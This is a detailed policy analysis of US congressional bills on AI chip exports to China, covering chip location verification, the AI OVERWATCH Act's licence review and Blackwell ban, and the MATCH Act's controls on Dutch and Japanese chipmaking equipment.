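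That is a good answer about the technology, but the group overstates what the law would do. It says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause in Huizenga's text provides only that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require one, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The group also says companies would keep the location data and tell the government only about credible evidence of diversion. BIS might choose to run the system that way, but the bill would let the agency keep its own record of every exported chip and who uses it.

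Beijing's suspicion of the H20 in July 2025 had some basis. Two months earlier, Foster had told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from booting up if they lacked the proper licence, which is close to a kill switch. Cotton's bill also directed Commerce to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. Transformer reported that the legislation seemed to have added to Chinese concerns. The sponsors have since dropped both ideas, though that may not reassure Chinese officials.

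The industry mainly worried that foreign governments would see American chips as tracking devices and turn to Huawei. Chip companies had also predicted that the diffusion rule would push buyers to Huawei. But Huawei still has few chips to spare, and the claim is hard to test before the location checks exist.

The direct cost is small. Avellar and Grunewald estimate it at under $1 million to update the chips' built-in software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $12.5 million about every 20 minutes, based on its August 2026 results. The estimates exclude what customers would spend on inspections and paperwork.

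Trade associations made the free-market objection that government shouldn't impose a technology before companies have tried it. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, and called the tracking requirements "burdensome". The Action Fund saw a catch-22, since the associations opposed wide use of the technology and then complained that it hadn't been widely used. The associations got part of what they wanted, because the June text requires Commerce to consult industry and report on feasibility before it writes the rule.

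In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, still described the tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's own representatives had told him otherwise in technical discussions, though never in writing. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Researchers had already shown a basic version working on H100s, and Nvidia has been developing its own location software, so the claim that the checks are infeasible is hard to believe. It is more reasonable to question whether they would work reliably across millions of chips.

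Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer in 2025 that checking where chips are makes sense only if the government wants to keep them from China, and he doubted that it would for much longer. The H200 approval that December partly proved him right. But the Blackwell chips that smugglers most want to sell are still banned, so the checks would still serve a purpose.

### The vote of 26 March 2026

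The committee took up the bill a week after the Super Micro indictment, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). All 42 members who voted supported it. Mast based his case for it almost entirely on the arms race and the Chinese military, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Huizenga stressed that the administration had given technical assistance and that industry had offered feedback.

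The result is good evidence that hardly anyone in Congress wants to be seen defending smugglers, but weaker evidence that members support strict checks, because the sponsors were willing to leave the Commerce Department so much discretion.

Companies that sell tracking technology liked the bill because it could bring them business. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a report by ASF and the location-checking firm GeoComply, predicted that electronic verification would be the main method, even though the bill also allowed inspections. By then the bill had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House, far short of a majority in either chamber. By November its supporters were hoping that the Senate would put it in the defence bill.

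## The AI OVERWATCH Act: Congress and chip licences

Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Unlike the Chip Security Act, it would restrict lawful sales. The bill now exists in several versions. The main House version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and a few other countries for at least two years. For weaker chips such as the H200, it would give Congress notice of every licence and 30 days to stop it.

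Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. In the week before the vote, the president's AI adviser, Nvidia and about a dozen conservative influencers came out against it.

### What would happen to one licence

The most detailed text is the one Mast filed in the U.S. House in June 2026 as an addition to the defence bill. On the day the bill became law, for example, the licence for 150,000 chips that BIS granted to Tencent would end. Until two weeks after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", BIS would have to refuse any new application within one business day.

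The strategy would have to include a finding on whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had based much of his case for the sales on the claim that it would, so the administration would have to put its evidence on record before any sales could resume.

BIS could then consider Tencent's application. At least 30 days before approving it, BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the proposed licence, with the number of chips and the buyer's name. It would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the supply of chips to Americans, the American lead in installed computing power, or national security. Under the strictest requirement, BIS would have to certify that Tencent has never supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities, even indirectly,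 and that the US government has no information suggesting otherwise. Tencent is on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, so an official would find it hard to certify this honestly.

Read literally, the certificate on computing power would rule out every sale, because any chip sold to China slightly narrows the American lead. BIS would probably read it more loosely. The text sets no penalty for a certificate that turns out to be wrong.

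### The ban on stronger chips

Mast added an outright ban to his bill before the committee vote, as part of a deal with Democrats. BIS would have to refuse a licence for any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, or a performance density of 21 or more on all but the smallest chips. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a density of about 19, so it falls under both limits. Blackwell chips are far above them.

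A second part of the ban applies much lower limits, taken from the October 2023 rules, to chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026. An H200 could still get a licence, but an equally powerful new chip could not. The lower limits are meant to stop Nvidia designing another chip to fit just under the threshold, as it did with the H800 and H20. They don't count memory bandwidth, so a new chip with the H20's processing power and density would escape the ban and face only the 30-day review, however fast its memory.

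The text of the measure has no end date, although Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) described it as a two-year ban. BIS could not change the thresholds until 24 months after it submitted the strategy. It would then need a majority vote of the departments that review licences, a consultation with Congress and a finding that the change would not harm national security. If the strategy arrived in January 2027, the thresholds would stay fixed until at least January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

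### The arms-sales model

Mast took the 30-day window from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. That law makes the government notify Congress 30 days before it approves a major arms sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block the sale with a joint resolution, but a president who wants the sale will veto it, so opponents need two-thirds of each chamber to override. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counted about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s, none of which had stopped a sale.

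Congress would find the chip version even harder to use. It would have to enact a resolution within the 30 days, but the Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. That would leave the House and Senate less than three weeks to pass the resolution, and they would still have to override any veto before the window closed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), Mast's original bill, would have given these resolutions priority in both chambers. His June text does not, so a minority of senators could delay a resolution until the 30 days ran out.

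Arms-sales review relies mostly on a custom that isn't in the 1976 law. The State Department shows the committees a proposed sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and generally does not proceed while a senior member objects. The two sides can then change or drop a sale without a public fight. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, doubted that this custom would develop for chips, because the administration opposes the bill, which is meant to constrain it. The custom does not always hold for arms either, as in February 2025, when the administration bypassed an objection and went ahead with $8 billion in sales to Israel.

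The ordinary review of arms sales has no equivalent ban, and it lets a president skip the waiting period in an emergency. Mast's bill has no emergency exception. Khawam thought the omission defensible because he could imagine no emergency that required the United States to send AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

### How the House and Senate versions differ

Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the GAIN AI Act, introduced a companion bill on 30 April 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) copies the House bill's ban, certificates and waiting period but has no clause on a joint resolution. Congress would learn who was buying what but could stop a sale only by passing an ordinary law.

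In July Banks got a milder version of the act into the Senate's defence bill. The last column below is based on his summary of that version, published by the local news site WBIW as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

| | House, December 2025 | House, June 2026 | Senate, April 2026 | Senate defence bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Licence possible after notice to Congress | Banned; limits fixed for at least 24 months | Same as House, June 2026 | Banned for 18 months |
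| Wait before a licence for weaker chips | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Not stated |
| Power to block a licence | Joint resolution, with priority for a vote | Joint resolution, without priority | No clause | Not mentioned |
| Test of the buyer | Safeguards against any military or intelligence use | The same, and no US information of such use | Same as House, June 2026 | No breach of existing rules on users and uses |
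| Test of American supply | Enough chips and parts for all American demand | No harm to American supply | Same as House, June 2026 | No harm to supply or diversion of factory capacity |

The original supply test was probably impossible to pass, since Nvidia expects to be short of supply until at least the end of its fiscal 2028. The June version gives BIS more discretion.

The July change to the buyer test matters more. BIS had already licensed chips for Tencent and Alibaba under the existing rules, so a certificate that a sale complies with those rules would not exclude either company. The ban is also shorter. If it started in January 2027, it would end in mid-2028, with about six months of Trump's term left. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December House and Senate leaders had agreed to put an 18-month ban in the final defence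 bill.

### Oren Cass's testimony

On 14 January 2026, the day after BIS released its H200 rule, Mast's committee held a hearing on the AI race with China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) lists three witnesses: Matt Pottinger, Oren Cass of American Compass, and Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden.

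Cass began with what he called his main message, that advanced computing power is essential and that the United States should deny it to its adversaries. He then said he had copied it word for word from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. This let him attack the H200 decision while praising the president's stated policy. He blamed the departure from that policy on executives who put short-term profit first, particularly Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had said that "China hawk" should be a badge of shame.

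Cass also thought the industry's arguments contradicted each other. Companies claimed that selling to China would make American technology permanently dominant there, but also that China was catching up so fast that they might as well make money while they could. This is a fair criticism of companies that say both, but it works less well against Sacks, who argued that China would catch up sooner if Washington refused to sell.

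Cass argued that setting export policy "is ultimately the responsibility of Congress". He supported the bill because officials would have to explain each licence and answer for it, instead of deciding in private. American Compass wanted a complete ban on such sales, so for Cass the bill was a compromise.

Pottinger based his argument on China's weakness. He quoted Alibaba's leading AI scientist, who put the chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20% at most and blamed the low odds on a shortage of computing power.

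### The campaign of 15 January

The day after the hearing, conservative accounts with large followings on X began attacking the bill, which had attracted little attention since December. They included those of the activist Laura Loomer, who has 1.8 million followers, and Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager. Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". That evening Sacks shared a post claiming that the bill would weaken Trump's strategy against China, and commented "Correct".

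The posts' main argument was about presidential authority. Several claimed that the bill would strip Trump of his power as commander in chief and, if Democrats won the House, give their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, a veto over China policy. An unnamed White House ally made the same point to Axios (2026) and called Mast "Huawei's Employee of the Month". Huang argued more soberly that Congress had given export controls to the Commerce Department for good reason and that one enforcer was enough.

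The claim about Jeffries is wrong, because the leader of the House could not block a sale alone. A joint resolution must also pass the Senate, and then needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Loomer also said Jeffries could "greenlight" sales, but the bill gives Congress no power to approve one. The posts were right that the bill would take a choice away from the president, as it would stop Trump from allowing Blackwell sales to China.

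Nvidia's public argument was about markets. Its spokesman told Axios that the administration's critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors on US blacklists, and that American companies should be able to compete for "vetted and approved" business. This repeated the earlier argument about Huawei and was weak for the same reason, since Huawei could already sell every chip it made.

Mast answered that it wasn't his job to be a yes-man to Sacks or Huang, and presented the bill as building on Trump's own limits on the most advanced chips. In the days before the vote, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson's group, gave the committee's Republicans a fact sheet that stressed China's admission that it could not beat the United States without better chips. The group added that the bill would speed up exports to allies, as Trump's plan intended. The bill does this by exempting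 American cloud companies that meet security standards from needing licences in most countries, much as the GAIN AI Act would have done.

### Attacks on motives, from both sides

The post Sacks endorsed claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were orchestrating the bill. Loomer added "Democrat AI executives" and named Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Another account wrote that a long list of Democrats had sponsored the bill.

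When the AI OVERWATCH Act was introduced, every sponsor was a Republican. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) names as supporters FDD Action and American Compass, both on the right, and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Oren Cass of American Compass said the bill was how "America First policy looks".

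The accusation was partly true. Former Biden officials did supply arguments for the bill, and FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) relies on one of them, Chris McGuire, for its estimate that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, and Microsoft, which also endorsed the bill, would gain from the exemption for cloud companies. These interests are a good reason to check the supporters' claims, but the posts did not dispute the estimate or any other figure.

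Supporters made their own accusations about money. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, published in the AI watchdog Midas Project's newsletter ModelRepublic, compared posts by about a dozen accounts. Two accounts used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two wrote "AI" with a small L in place of the capital I, which is hard to do without copying. Several of the accounts had joined earlier campaigns linked to Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers to post.

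This is good evidence that some of the posts had a common source. It doesn't show who wrote the text or whether anyone paid for it, and ModelRepublic acknowledged that allies might simply have shared talking points. Nvidia and Influenceable did not reply to its questions, which it sent on a Friday night. Loomer has denied in general terms that she takes money for posts. The bill's supporters weren't alone in suspecting coordination, as the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, also asked whether the campaign was coordinated.

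Mast went beyond the evidence when he accused Huang and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies. At the committee's meeting, Bill Huizenga said people were "literally being paid" for their opinions, and Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, blamed foreign governments as well as corporate lobbyists.

### The vote of 21 January

The campaign changed few votes in the committee. Two Republicans, Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, voted against the bill without explaining why. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted present and told colleagues that "Congress is not a good regulator," according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). He wanted Congress to review a sale at the start of the application, so that the review would not delay production.

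Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, preferred to ban H200 sales and had introduced a bill to do so. He accepted Mast's version because it banned Blackwell sales for at least two years. Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California and other Democrats on the committee also supported it after Mast added the Blackwell ban.

Most Republicans on the committee were willing to limit the president's power over chip sales, but not to declare that he had made a dangerous decision. The same day, Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed a statement that selling H200s to China endangered national security. The committee rejected it along party lines, even though it would have had no legal effect and Mast had publicly said that he advised Trump against the sales.

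Mast said his amendment drew partly on technical assistance from the administration. Departments often help to draft bills they don't support, so this is weak evidence of the White House's position. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, could decide whether the full House voted on the bill, but he had not taken a position on it.

### Should Congress or the president decide?

The claim that the Constitution gives the president control of chip exports is weak. The Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", and BIS restricts chips under a law that Congress passed in 2018. Congress has also taken back such decisions before. In the defence bill for fiscal year 1999, it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's controls to the State Department's stricter ones because it was alarmed that American companies were passing technology to China.

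The president's constitutional powers over foreign affairs limit how Congress can step in. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by its own vote and must pass a law that goes to the president. The House version therefore uses a joint resolution. Khawam noted that no court has struck down the same mechanism in the arms-sales law.

It is harder to say whether Congress or the executive branch would make better decisions. A licence may depend on classified intelligence about the buyer and technical details of the chip, and 30 days gives committees little time to study either. Khawam worried that Congress would have to choose between letting through sales it hadn't examined and blocking them on incomplete information. A president may also want to offer chips in a negotiation and withdraw them later. The American Action Forum had defended the H20 bargain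 as a trade-off for the president to weigh.

The sponsors saw such bargains as the problem, since the administration had allowed exports of the H20 and then the H200 without a vote in Congress. The public did not learn how many chips BIS had licensed until November 2026, when Mast published the records. The bill would have given the committees the buyer's name and the number of chips at least 30 days before each approval.

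That advance notice is the easiest part of the bill to defend, because it adds only a month's delay and leaves the final decision with the administration. The ban is riskier. Khawam would have preferred case-by-case review of Blackwell sales, because a ban written into law tends to outlast the reasons for it. He acknowledged that such review would depend on an administration willing to take Congress's objections seriously.

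### Divisions on the right

Economic nationalists and security conservatives supported the bill together. Their opponents were the president's AI adviser, Nvidia, and media figures who treated the bill as a test of loyalty to Trump. Free-market arguments played a smaller part than they had in the fight over the GAIN AI Act. In the January posts, the economist Peter St Onge came closest to making a free-market argument when he warned that Congress is where "lobbyists make the rules".

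In May, Heritage Action's House lobbyist rejected the idea that supporting free markets means selling to the highest bidder even when the Chinese Communist Party controls the buyer (West 2026, *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?*). West compared the chip sales to American companies selling Apollo parts to the Soviet Union. He also wrote that the bill would put into law Trump's ban on selling China the H200, the Blackwell and its successor, the Rubin, although Trump had approved the H200 five months earlier and the bill would let BIS license it.

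None of the main groups changed sides. Heritage Action was not on the committee's list of supporters in January, but it was campaigning for the bill by May and still supported it in an August letter with American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation. Opposition also continued outside the White House. In November, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, asked in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

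Banks moved further than the groups did. His April bill dropped the joint resolution, the part critics had attacked in January as a threat to the president's authority. By July the bill had a shorter ban and a weaker test of the buyer, and he was presenting it as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy".

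## Chipmaking equipment and the MATCH Act

Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, cast one of the two votes against the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026. Ten weeks later he co-sponsored the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which covers chipmaking equipment. The bill would give the Netherlands and Japan a few months to restrict their toolmakers' business with China as tightly as the United States restricts that of American toolmakers. If they refused, the United States would apply its own rules to the Dutch and Japanese companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April.

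### What the machines do

A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, a deposition tool lays down a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it with light, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film. Finer patterns fit more transistors on the chip and reduce the power needed for each calculation. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips.

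Five companies sell 80% to 85% of chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Three are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron) and one is Dutch (ASML). ASML has about 83% of the lithography market.

ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019, at the first Trump administration's request. Chinese factories rely instead on ASML's previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which shine light through a layer of water to sharpen the image. These suit 28-nanometre chips, but factories can also use them to make 7-nanometre chips, which are close to the leading edge, by exposing the same layer of a chip several times. According to *Export Control Loopholes* (Ball, 2025), these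 machines are used to make all of Huawei's AI chips and all of China's own high-bandwidth memory.

Huawei's limited output, which comes up throughout the debate over chip sales, therefore depends on what a Dutch company is allowed to sell and repair. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap aimed for Chinese-made immersion machines by 2025, but no Chinese company has yet built a commercially viable one. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said that without foreign tools China "can't make their own chips" and probably won't be able to for years.

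### Where American and allied rules differ

The House China committee found that China spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024. That was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022, when Washington first restricted sales of such tools. Chinese state-owned companies accounted for 69% of the 2024 spending.

Governments ban sales of the most advanced machines to all of China, and ban sales of a longer list of machines to particular Chinese companies or to factories that make advanced chips. Buyers can get around the second kind of ban. The Dutch government lets ASML sell some immersion machines, such as the NXT:1980i, to certain Chinese firms for making older chips, and Ball testified that the buyers then stockpile them or move them to more advanced production lines. ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024.

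The allies' rules are looser than the American ones. American companies generally can't sell to or service China's advanced factories, but Tokyo Electron can sell them tools that do the same job. ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers also still maintain machines there. As Washington tightened its rules, the foreign toolmakers earned substantially more from the Chinese companies on US blacklists.

But American toolmakers still sold heavily to China. It provided 36% of Applied Materials' revenue in 2024, the same share as ASML's, compared with 44% of Tokyo Electron's, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The House committee also thought that Lam might have moved sales from blacklisted Chinese companies to new substitutes before Washington restricted those too. And BIS blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in 2020 but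 kept licensing equipment for it. Some of the gap therefore resulted from US policy, and persuading the Dutch would not close that part.

The House committee recommended a much wider ban covering every tool that can handle the 300-millimetre silicon wafers modern factories use. If allies did not adopt the ban, the committee wanted the US government to impose it on their companies.

### Dean Ball's testimony

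Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before he joined the Foundation for American Innovation. On 20 November 2025 he testified in a personal capacity to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee led by Bill Huizenga, the main House sponsor of the Chip Security Act. Ball said Washington had denied China advanced chips but had failed to deny it "the machines that make the machines", which were perhaps more important.

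He called the existing policy "the worst of both worlds" because American toolmakers lost sales while China got equivalent tools from their competitors. He also pointed out that American and allied firms can still sell China some components of even the most advanced lithography machines, which helps Chinese companies build their own.

Ball asked whether China should be able to buy machines for making ordinary chips, but did not try to settle the question. A country that dominated production of those chips could cut off supplies to the world's carmakers, much as China had used its control of rare earths. On advanced chips, he wanted Washington to keep negotiating with its allies and to extend American rules to their products if the talks did not succeed soon.

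Ball took no position on the chip controls, saying only that people were debating them vigorously and that they threatened to drive away developers who build software around Nvidia's and AMD's products. David Sacks makes the same argument about developers to support selling chips to China. Ball named him among the officials who recognised the danger from ASML's immersion machines.

### How the bill would work

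Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027 in the version that its Republican sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered the committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

Officials would have 90 days to list the "key chokepoint" machines and parts, meaning those that China and a few other adversaries cannot make in large numbers at a quality close to the market leader's. They would have to consider parts such as light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. American diplomats would meanwhile ask the Netherlands and Japan to apply a presumption of denial to chokepoint machines going anywhere in China. They would ask for the same presumption on every item going to China's advanced chip factories, the restricted plants of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and any Chinese company that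 makes chipmaking tools. Factories that foreign companies already run in China would be exempt.

By 29 August 2027, officials would have to certify that the allies had done this or give Congress the names of those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, for a government that was taking concrete steps. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself.

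Under the MATCH Act, the United States would claim authority over machines built in the Netherlands through the foreign direct product rule, which it already applies to Nvidia chips from Taiwan. The act would cover any machine that has any American content or contains a chip presumably designed or made using American technology. That describes practically every modern machine. BIS would write to the foreign companies' chief executives to explain the rules and the penalties. It could lift the controls once a foreign government had matched them, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the government had weakened its own.

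Chinese factories could use the time before the deadlines to buy as much equipment as they can. Baumgartner's text addresses this risk by requiring officials who ask for more time to tell Congress how they are preventing stockpiling.

The House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), which McCormick co-sponsored, and the Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) were considerably tougher.

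| | House bill, 2 April 2026 | Senate bill, 13 April 2026 | Baumgartner's substitute, 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Tools that must be on the list | Includes all immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools | Includes the same tools | Tools that already face a presumption of denial, and some other entries on the US control list |
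| Servicing at covered factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required, with no policy of refusal |
| Huawei and Hua Hong (a Chinese chipmaker) | Named, along with their partners | Named, along with their partners | Not named |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The substitute's ordinary deadline equals the original deadline plus its full extension. The committee adopted a further amendment from Baumgartner before it voted. Supporters kept describing the deadline as 150 days, as the Vandenberg Coalition, a conservative foreign-policy group, did in June in its *PRIMER* (2026). The version that senators later put in the defence bill also gives allies 150 days, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

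Unlike the House substitute, the Senate bill assesses China's progress only once, as of the day it becomes law. The test is whether China can meet 75% of adversary countries' demand for a tool, and whether chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use the Chinese version. A machine that China mastered in 2029 would therefore stay under export controls. Under the House substitute, officials review the list every year, which is a little like the floating benchmark that John Moolenaar proposed for chips, although some tools stay on the list regardless.

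### Repairing the machines already there

China has already bought hundreds of these machines, so the servicing clause could matter more than the ban on new sales. Servicing in the bill covers repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron station staff full-time at Chinese factories to recalibrate tools and replace worn parts. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without these workers. But many of the engineers are Chinese and hired locally, so they could take their skills to a Chinese employer.

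Parts would be harder to replace than staff. An immersion machine needs a new laser from time to time, usually from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from the Japanese company Gigaphoton. It is unclear whether the bill would stop them from supplying lasers, and a Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to offer substitutes. ChinaTalk expected advanced Chinese factories to keep running, but thought that if ASML's machines broke down permanently, China might be unable to make advanced chips for some years.

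The substitute would require a US licence for this work but would not require officials to deny applications. This makes the clause much weaker than the one in the original bill, because BIS could approve every repair if a future administration wanted to please Beijing or The Hague.

### Who softened it, and who voted no

Baumgartner's first version of the bill alarmed companies in the United States and abroad. American toolmakers had long complained that they had to refuse sales that foreign rivals then took, and they wanted allied countries to match US rules. But the bill also added new countrywide restrictions, including one on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam and its competitor Tokyo Electron make. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) quoted an expert who called the bill a "runaway train". Two weeks after introducing it, Baumgartner had a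 draft that dropped the new curbs on etching tools but kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines.

Another clause in the substitute favours American companies by providing that nothing in the bill directs officials to impose controls that the allies do not match in practice.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records the 36 to 8 vote but does not name the eight. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, had proposed and withdrawn an amendment. The committee's two earlier chip bills had drawn less opposition. At the same meeting, the committee voted 44 to 0 for a bill from Huizenga on coordinating semiconductor supply chains with other countries, so the eight probably objected to the threat against allies, or to its cost, rather than to working with them.

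### Why people who disagree about chips agree about machines

Sacks wants to sell China chips to take business from Huawei. Lithography machines help Huawei's suppliers make more chips, so his own argument is a reason to withhold them. People who want to ban chip sales also need to keep the machines out of China, because otherwise China can make the chips it can't buy. If it could, some supporters of a ban, such as Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation, would have to rethink the chip controls.

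FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) endorsed the bill on the day of its introduction as a way to close "the allied gap". In an August letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, representatives of the foundation, American Compass and Heritage Action asked House leaders to pass it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had opposed the H200 sales, called the bill critical to American and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

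AI safety researchers have their own reason to restrict chipmaking equipment. Their case for governing AI through chips relies on outside governments being able to count China's chips and withhold them, which would be impossible if China could supply itself with machines and chips. Dario Amodei's 2024 proposal to keep chips from adversaries already covered the machines. Researchers who fear that chip controls make Beijing less willing to negotiate would have the same reason to worry about the MATCH Act.

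The agreement is also partly due to who would lose money. Limits on chip sales cost Nvidia, which lobbies in Washington, while the MATCH Act would mostly cost the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. The office of Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican who sponsored the Senate bill, complained of allied companies "backfilling" for American ones (Office of Sen. Ricketts, 2026). When the bill also threatened sales by Lam, an American company, its sponsors changed it within two weeks.

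The free-market case against the bill has to be inferred from what market-oriented analysts wrote about chips. ITIF's "death spiral" argument is stronger for toolmakers than for Nvidia, because toolmakers get a far larger share of their revenue from China. But the bill would stop foreign competitors from picking up the sales that American companies lose, which Ball complained happens under the current rules. The most direct appeal to free trade came from the Chinese embassy, whose spokesman asked Washington in July to respect "the law of the market economy and free trade rules" (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

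### Would it speed up China's own machines?

ASML has repeatedly criticised the bill and argues that a forced cut-off would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The argument deserves an answer even though ASML has an obvious interest in making it.

The House China committee answered that Beijing could hardly try harder to build its own chipmaking machines. Beijing set targets for domestic machines in 2015, years before the broad controls. Its main chip investment fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds, and the committee doubted that Chinese toolmakers could usefully spend much more. Their share of the Chinese market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and much of that period came before the October 2022 rules.

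This deals with money but not customers. A Chinese factory that can buy from Lam has little reason to try a Chinese etching tool that breaks down more often. If it can't buy from Lam, it has to use the Chinese tool, and the toolmaker gets orders and learns what to fix. Controls probably do speed up Chinese toolmaking in this way.

How much that matters depends on the tool. ChinaTalk judged that Chinese etching and deposition tools were already at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though perhaps slower and hard to make in sufficient numbers. Cutting off foreign supplies of these tools could well lead Chinese toolmakers to close the remaining gap. China is much further behind in lithography. ASML has only one supplier for its lenses and mirrors, the German company Zeiss, and has said it would effectively have to stop business if it lost Zeiss for long. Chinese companies have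 no optics of that quality, and more orders would not quickly enable them to make any.

The substitute partly reflects this difference, since it drops the countrywide curb on cryogenic etching tools and keeps the one on immersion lithography. But it would still block foreign etching tools from China's most advanced factories, the customers a Chinese toolmaker would learn the most from. It would also block parts for Chinese toolmakers, which should slow them down. On balance, the objection is a good reason to concentrate on lithography, but a weaker reason to leave chipmaking machines unrestricted.

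### Would it drive the allies away?

Allied companies could in theory escape American rules by removing American technology from their products. The bill leaves them little room to do so gradually, because its threshold for American content is zero. ASML would have to replace the light sources from Cymer, its San Diego subsidiary, and find chips that nobody had designed or made with American tools. It could not do that in the five years before the House version expires.

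Political damage is more likely. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considered the pipeline dispute an imperfect comparison, since the Dutch and Japanese have had years of warning and stand to lose company revenue, not energy supplies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* was more doubtful, calling the idea that Washington could align its allies' rules "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

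ASML's sales in China have fallen to about a fifth of its total sales, and up to $9 billion of them could be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JPMorgan estimated that the MATCH Act could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

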